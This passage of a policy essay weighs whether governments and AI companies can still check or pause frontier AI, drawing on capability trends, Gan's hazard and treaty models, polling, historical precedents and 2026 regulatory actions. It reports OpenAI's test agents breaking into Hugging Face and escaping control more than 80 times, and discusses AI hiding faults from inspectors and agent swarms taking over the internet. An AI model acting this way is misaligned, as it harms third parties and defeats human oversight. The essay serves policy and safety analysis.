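| Technical: can people check and stop what companies build? | Outsiders find faults before release, and a halt order works when someone tests it | Nobody can test the strongest models, or copies keep running after a halt order |
| Economic: have companies committed too much money to stop? | Owners can cancel projects and still earn money from the data centres they have | Switching off dangerous systems would cut off food, power or medical care |
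| Political: is the will absent, or impossible to create? | Voters can replace lawmakers, and companies obey new rules | A government orders a stop and can't enforce it |

### How much changes while a government decides

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

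Suppose a government takes 24 months to draft a rule, pass it and bring it into force. In that time the horizon would double 6.7 times, from 27 hours of work today to about 2,700, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person. A fixed threshold would go out of date even sooner. If the rule applied only to models with a horizon of more than 100 hours, because none existed when lawmakers wrote it, the first such model would arrive in about seven months.

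The measurements behind this calculation are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimates that a systematic error in the human working times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but errors in it compound. A 10% error either way would change the hundredfold increase to as little as 67-fold or as much as 170-fold.

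Progress could also return to its earlier pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, they would grow less than sixteenfold in 24 months. But Cotra, who works at METR, has also found it easy to guess too low. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast was too low.

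A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to work a computer can't check. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check each answer. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly found that progress has sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics.

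Everyday work inside AI companies seems harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks and would still grow a hundredfold in two years. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the hundredfold increase may fit benchmarks much better than real work.

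A model with a horizon a hundred times longer also wouldn't be a hundred times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a true scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement. An increase from one hour to two might matter more or less than an increase from 500 hours to 1,000.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace could increase further if AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed investigation of this so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

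The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that about 80% of it comes from AI. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are both right, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

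Outsiders can't check the stronger part of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that "we are running out of time". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He also writes that "we could stop the labs", or that they could choose to stop, so even on this gloomy reading the deadline is close but has not passed.

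The extrapolation requires AI to take over work it can't yet do. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

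### Whether people can keep checking

These figures don't directly measure whether people can control the models. A company could have very capable AI and still be able to test it and turn it off. In the July incident, OpenAI failed for weeks to notice what its agents were doing, but it was able to end the tests once it understood. OpenAI's two pauses showed that a frontier company can halt its most valuable training.

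Outside experts can also still judge the danger when a company gives them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review worked as a check because METR disagreed with the company and published its disagreement, but it depended on Anthropic's permission.

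AI companies may give outsiders less to examine in future. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally, mostly because companies want to stay ahead of competitors and computing power is scarce. The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", but almost all favoured more transparency.

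Twenty of the 25 people interviewed also named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The 25 don't represent the whole field, because the interviewers looked for people who had worked on the subject and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part. One professor explained how profit could weaken human checks, saying that once AI can carry out whole research projects, people become the slowest part of the process and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

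*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each company publish how long it takes to build something and how long it takes to check it. If checking took longer relative to building every quarter, that would be an early sign that people were losing control. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training software each day, and its staff can review 300. The company must then slow the agents, hire more reviewers, let another AI do the checking or accept 700 unread changes a day. The paper also proposes that companies show that someone has used or tested the power to stop, because an untested power might not work.

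### Money already spent and money only promised

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The $895 billion mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's later prospectus. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the $3 trillion would count some data centres twice, because Anthropic rents computing power from several of the same companies.

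Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors will not let the companies slow down, since nobody can take back what the companies have built and the rest of the money is a bet on speed. But money a company has already spent is not a reason to spend more. For example, a hypothetical company plans to spend $100 billion on data centres. It has already spent $30 billion, which it cannot recover. Another $40 billion is under contracts that it can cancel for a quarter of their value, and it has not yet ordered the last $30 billion. If it stops now, it pays $10 billion in cancellation fees and keeps $60 billion.

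Stopping would still cost the company the profit it expected from the unbuilt data centres. But during a pause in training stronger models, it could use the finished data centres to sell access to its existing models. One of the pauses the AI Futures Project has proposed would use all the computing power for this.

Real commitments are harder to escape than this example suggests. A 30-year lease may have no exit clause, and a supplier that borrowed to build a data centre could fail if its main customer left. Shareholders who paid for rapid growth would lose money too. The $3 trillion total doesn't show how much the companies could still cancel. But people have recovered from financial losses like these before. The losses would become a true obstacle only if the economy came to depend on AI systems so heavily that stopping them would cause deaths.

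The same spending makes AI easier to regulate in one respect. A government that wants to limit the training of frontier models has to watch only a few companies, whose enormous data centers use a great deal of electricity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research indicating that officials could detect and monitor this computing power, and could tell whether it was being used for training or for serving customers. Inspectors could count chips much as they once counted missiles. This advantage would shrink if developers learned to train equally capable models on far less hardware.

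### What lobbying reveals about the obstacle

The owners of those data centres also have a lot of money to spend on influencing the rules. As described earlier, OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits, and Rendall and colleagues trace much of the talk of a race with China to lobbying by the technology industry.

Anthropic has lobbied Congress for its own bill, which was confidential until Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

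If a court has to find that a catastrophe is imminent before the government can act, the government may be unable to act until after the last good chance to prevent it. A company that successfully lobbied for such a rule could bring the point of no return closer, even if it built no AI systems itself.

Lobbying is also evidence that governments still have power over AI companies. A company has no reason to fight a law that can't pass or that it can safely ignore. It would be much more worrying if companies stopped lobbying because they no longer cared what lawmakers did.

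### Whether the political will could exist

American voters say they want stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In the survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans), and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

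These numbers probably overstate the support, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys and nobody told them what an off switch would cost. The questions that made people choose between two policies are more informative:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
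| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |

Most voters therefore prefer rules to a ban, and a ban to no rules. The survey used volunteers from online panels, who can differ from other voters even after weighting. It took place a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how the attack affected opinion.

A large majority may still have little influence if few people base their vote on the issue. Voters who want an off switch may care more about prices or immigration, so a candidate can safely ignore their views on AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't mean it will decide their own vote. Support for international action was also lower, with 55% in favour of coordinating standards with allies. An agreement with China might be even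 less popular.

It is therefore mostly lawmakers who lack the will to act, and they can change their minds or lose their seats. Anthropic withdrew two models on the US government's order in June, which shows that the government can stop a company when it wants to. Showing that political action had become impossible would take stronger evidence, such as an elected majority passing a law that AI companies were able to disregard.

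### How much safety a delay could buy

If governments did act, the benefit would depend on how much danger a delay removes. Halving a danger doesn't always halve the chance of catastrophe. Gan adds up the hazard over every month of a period to get the cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the period is then:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Halving the cumulative hazard behind a 75% chance of catastrophe, from 1.386 to 0.693, lowers the chance to 50%, not 37.5%. Surviving a 75% danger is like winning two coin tosses in a row, which has a one in four chance. Halving the hazard removes one toss, leaving a 50% chance of losing the other. Halving the hazard again lowers the chance of catastrophe to 29%. When the chance is small, halving the hazard cuts it almost in half, so 10% falls to about 5%.

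To estimate how much a delay helps, Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A year of this research leaves 36% of that hazard, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, because the company still has a somewhat dangerous model while it waits. The total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project judged that strict safety rules would lower the danger from 75% to about 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce that judgement, so the 40% is not an independent result. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan calculates that if the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could keep the monthly danger below about 5% without delaying development by more than a year.

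### What happens if one country pauses, or two

A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country to the same model. In the paper, the leading country is six months ahead of a follower that learns partly from the leader's discoveries. As in Gan's model of competing companies, the danger lasts until one side has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed.

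If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is about 80%. This is higher than 75% because the follower's AI is dangerous too. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the chance is 29%. The leader can't pause for longer without letting the follower overtake it. If both countries pause for 24 months, continue their safety research and keep their word, the chance is 6.7%. The 29% and 6.7% figures cover the pause and all development after it until the first country finishes.

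They depend heavily on the assumptions:

| | Both race | Leader pauses 12 months | Both pause 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 80% | 29% | 6.7% |
| Development at full speed takes 36 months | 87% | 49% | 26% |
| Danger continues until both countries finish | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Starting risk is 25% instead of 75% | 28% | about 7% | about 1.4% |

Gan gives every figure except those for the two pauses in the last row, which are calculated by shrinking all the hazards in proportion and leaving the benefit of safety research unchanged. A starting risk of 25% is closer to what some others believe, such as the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave that figure for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Pausing together is the safest option in every row, so its ranking doesn't depend on the 75% figure, although the number of percentage points by which it lowers the risk does.

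The third row is the most discouraging. The main case assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If it can't, the second country continues with AI that it has made less safe, and the chance of catastrophe is 79% even after two years of shared restraint. An agreement would therefore need to make the second country's AI safer as well as delay its progress.

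Some national rules could increase the global danger. In Gan's analysis, it rises from 80% to 97% if the leader slows down only when its monthly risk gets too high. The leader then slows down late, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up with equally dangerous models. But if the leader moves computing power from customers to safety research until safety has 25% of the total, the danger falls to 57% without slowing the leader at all. A country could do this without waiting for an agreement with other countries.

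### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

These calculations assume that nobody cheats during the 24-month pause. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project moves faster the later it begins. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader has less time to discover the project and respond as the pause goes on, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive.

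In Gan's example, the countries stop finding the agreement worthwhile in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The agreement would therefore break down before the 24-month pause ended, and the 6.7% could not be reached without better terms. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, it could last until month 25.5.

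If faster construction of data centres doubled computing power every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. So governments that might want a pause later have a reason to limit construction now, when companies can still cancel much of it.

Gan assumed, without evidence, how much the countries value winning, surviving and monitoring, so these dates aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more credible than the dates. It implies that a treaty should require faster detection each year, because an inspection system that is good enough in the first year may not be in the third.

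### Plans for 2040 and forecasts for 2050

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay, slowing AI development so that superintelligence arrives no earlier than 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. In the version that Gan examines, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. By Gan's reasoning, a five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring or stronger safety terms than in the basic example.

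The plan's supporters know that governments may refuse. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an American administration that has only just accepted the idea of AI safety. These obstacles are all forms of unwillingness. If both governments changed their minds, they could try the plan, though they would still have to solve the problem of verification.

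Whether 2029 is soon enough depends on how fast AI advances, and forecasts of that differ by decades. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported much slower expectations in June 2026. It asked when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median for forecasters with outstanding records was 2047.

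The forecasts disagree partly because they are for different milestones. AI might automate AI research long before it surpasses the best lawyers and managers. The slower forecasts also date from April and May, before METR's findings about Anthropic. Those findings are a reason to expect faster progress than the panel did, but they mostly concern tasks with checkable answers, and the panel's milestone includes a lot of work that doesn't have checkable answers.

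If the panel is right, AI won't have reached the level of top human experts by 2035. A pause that starts only when AI reaches that level would then have almost no downside for the next 20 years, while a pause with a fixed start date could begin too early. If Todd's extrapolation is right, the most dangerous period in Gan's model could begin in 2027 and end before anyone signs an agreement in 2029. Governments that don't know which forecast is correct could agree on the trigger and the inspections now and leave the date of the pause open.

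## Testing whether institutions can correct course in time

Premise 4 could be false even if governments are slow and clumsy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a new species. On this view, society has many chances to correct course and doesn't need to take all of them.

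*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument that September. AI changes society in four stages: a company builds a more capable model, someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. Suppose a model can choose the right drug as well as a doctor can. A software firm still has to connect it to medical records, doctors have to learn when to trust it, and somebody has to decide who pays for its mistakes. A hospital, an insurer or a regulator can refuse at any of these steps. The delays can last decades. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

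Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow change even if the models improve quickly. In his slides, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Both men also doubt that AI could become superintelligent by improving itself, because a better design doesn't remove obstacles in the outside world. So the theorems that AI proved in 2026 don't refute their view, nor would a disappointing new model have confirmed it.

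In a separate argument about safety, they say they think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. Similarly, a bank can't be sure that every cashier is honest, so it limits how much each can pay out and has someone else check the books.

### Resilience or restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

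Restricting models, they argue, relies on one chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals catch up within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to control open-weight models, then perhaps ordinary access to closed ones, and then what researchers may publish. If a cheaper training method defeated those controls, a society that had neglected its defences would be in serious danger.

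This is a strong argument about misuse, and it doesn't depend on a forecast. Better hospital backups are worth having whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or never. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique written under the name oliviahelens, summarises the other half of the policy as the claim that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal.

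But resilience alone isn't enough to deal with an existential risk, because people can recover only if enough of them survive and still have the power to act. Resilience helps prevent extinction only by stopping smaller disasters from growing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. In that case, a plan that relied on recovery could fail completely.

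### How the argument fared in 2026

Some of the year's events fit their view well. Naam found that models did much better on benchmarks than on everyday work inside AI companies, as one would expect if useful adoption is slow. Open-weight models stayed only months behind closed ones, so restriction caused little delay. The discovery of weaknesses in cryptography gave defenders a chance to replace the affected algorithms before an attack, although this will take years.

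The attack on Hugging Face fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less well. They write that AI's risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Customers had not yet had a chance to adopt or refuse the agents, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gave no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point about criminals, who can attack with a technology without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

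The attack also casts doubt on how easy control is. Better security would have prevented it, but a cheap safeguard protects people only if the company uses it, which raises the question of who can make a company do so.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government isn't known for being good at such things. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They warned that governments would have to invest in resilience or eventually resort to harsher, less effective measures.

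### How long earlier corrections took

To correct course, somebody has to detect the problem, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and somebody has to enforce the decision, all before the harm becomes permanent. Three twentieth-century cases give an idea of how long this can take.

| Problem | Early warning | First binding rule or treaty | Effective action | Years from warning to effective action |
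|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | 1974 | 1978, US ban on most spray cans using them | 1996, rich countries end nearly all production of the main ones | 22 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1924 | 1973, first federal limits | 1986, limits remove over 90% of the lead | 62 |
| US and Soviet medium-range missiles | 1977 | 1987, treaty signed | 1991, both sides finish destroying them | 14 |

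In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments tightened it repeatedly. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

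Profit eventually helped bring about limits on CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years, but it came to support international limits and could sell the substitutes. The delay did lasting damage, but scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

Leaded petrol is a much worse precedent. In October 1924, lead poisoning killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey, and public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The US Surgeon General responded in 1927 with a voluntary limit on lead, set at the highest level refiners already used. For decades afterwards, the industry paid for much of the research into its product's safety. The federal government did not impose mandatory limits until the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution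 rules. Institutions did correct course, but by then two generations of children had breathed the lead, and the damage to their brains was permanent.

The missile case involved two governments that deeply distrusted each other. In 1977, the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt pointed out that new Soviet missiles were creating an imbalance in Europe. Ten years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind, and from 1988 each let the other's inspectors onto its sites. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as evidence that rivals can check each other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

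Even the fastest of these corrections took 14 years, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed. AI also differs in ways that make delay more dangerous. Unlike lead, it could become more harmful every few months, and unlike missiles, it could learn to hide from inspectors. Copies of a model are also harder to find than CFC factories were. Governments could watch the ozone layer thin before the damage became catastrophic, but an AI system that hid its faults might give no such warning.

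Other differences make it easier to regulate AI in time. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and some of their leaders are asking for regulation, unlike refiners in 1924. In each of the older cases, deciding what to do took longer than enforcing the decision. Once a government has a law it can use, it can act on AI in days, as the United States did in June 2026.

### The order that stopped two models

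On June 12, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the US Commerce Department used a binding export-control order to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that governments can no longer control AI companies, but it is weaker evidence that they can control AI safely. The order kept the models from customers for less than three weeks, and a ban on sales doesn't stop a company from training or testing the next model. A similar order would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were running inside OpenAI.

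The rules the government follows are also unclear. An executive order that month had set up a "voluntary framework" under which officials can examine top models for up to 30 days before release, with a provision that it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

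Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order seems to do at least the last of these. Their worry about such powers is reasonable, since only four months earlier the same administration had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over military use. If a government can stop a dangerous model without giving reasons, it can also stop a safe one to punish its maker, or approve a dangerous one as a favour.

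### Laws, promises and inquiries

Other government measures of 2025 and 2026 attracted as much attention as the June order, but they differ greatly in whether anyone has to obey them:

| Measure | Is it binding? | Who enforces it? | Has it stopped anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Yes | Commerce Department | Sale of two models, for 19 days |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody | No |
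| California's SB 53 | Yes | State attorney general | It contains no power to block a model |
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission, for frontier models | No known withdrawal of a frontier model |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Only if a court grants an order | State court | Not yet |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Its demands for information are | The commission, through the courts | Not yet |

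President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

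The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies agreed to on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding.

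A company could meet all these deadlines without changing how it trains its models. It could hire an auditor on December 31, show the auditor little, and write standards that describe what it already does. The Surgeon General's limit on lead had this fault. The accord has so far produced only promises and deadlines, but it may still be useful, because an auditor who finds something alarming will be hard to ignore, and lawmakers can later turn a common practice into a legal duty.

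### What the laws in force allow

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, such as hiding an incident or breaking a published plan. But the law gives nobody the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

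Anthropic supported that law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. Its chief executive explains why in Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*: in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He now thinks transparency is not enough. He proposes that frontier models should go through compulsory outside testing, as aircraft do, for four dangers:

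- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that makes the other dangers worse.

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with protection against political favouritism.

This would be a real power to stop a company, and much better designed than the June order. Amodei also worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. But the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophe in court before blocking a model. An essay in favour of strong regulation doesn't count for much if the company's lobbyists ask for something weaker. Amodei's proposal also focuses on release, and would need to cover internal testing too to deal with an incident like the one in July.

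The European Union has the strongest general law. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market.

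Those penalties are large enough to matter, but the Commission has been able to impose them for only a few months and does not appear to have taken a frontier model off the market. Its reach is also limited, because a company that lost access to Europe could keep training in the United States. The company would lose many customers, which is a strong reason to comply but would not deter a government project or a company convinced it was about to win the race.

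### Suing after the harm

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

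The suit is unusual because it concerns models that OpenAI was testing, not just products it sold. If the judge ordered OpenAI to test agents only with certain safeguards, the state would be restricting a part of the business that the June order didn't cover.

Whether the fines worry OpenAI could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the size of each fine. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 of them would bring $200,000 in fines. At its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, OpenAI takes in that amount in under three minutes. If the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading promise about safety, a million such customers would bring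 the total to $2.5 billion.

The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, Smalley reports, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and wouldn't describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and a court has yet to decide who is right. If the allegation is true, even a state with legal powers couldn't promptly find out what had happened inside a frontier company, and every later step in correcting a problem depends on detecting it first.

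Courts are better suited to harms with identifiable victims. Boone notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous advice. These cases may make chatbots safer. But Bonta sued four months after the agents' attack, and a court may take years to reach a final decision. A judge can issue a temporary order sooner, but only if someone asks for one and shows why the matter can't wait.

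The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies have to respond or challenge the demands, but an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models work. The commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices would let it punish a company that lied about safety, but that power applies less well to a company that disclosed it was taking a terrible risk.

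### Whether companies can agree to slow down

If governments are slow, companies might restrain one another. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the industry should improve its models more slowly. Veiga reported Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees.

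Rosenbacke and colleagues record the responses. Altman agreed and promised the same access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Others in the industry said companies should focus on good engineering and let independent evaluators ask the questions. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models from resisting correction or shutdown, acting beyond their authorised scope, adopting goals nobody gave them or hiding their reasoning from auditors.

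The promise of access has had some effect, since METR spent weeks at Anthropic and OpenAI has invited four research organisations to examine its models. But nobody agreed on a pace of development, and both companies released stronger models in November. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only so far without losing their lead over China, and that a stronger global agreement is unlikely. A company can sincerely hold these views and still develop AI at full speed.

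Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal on November 30. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. For this, they need a measure that all of them accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

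perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

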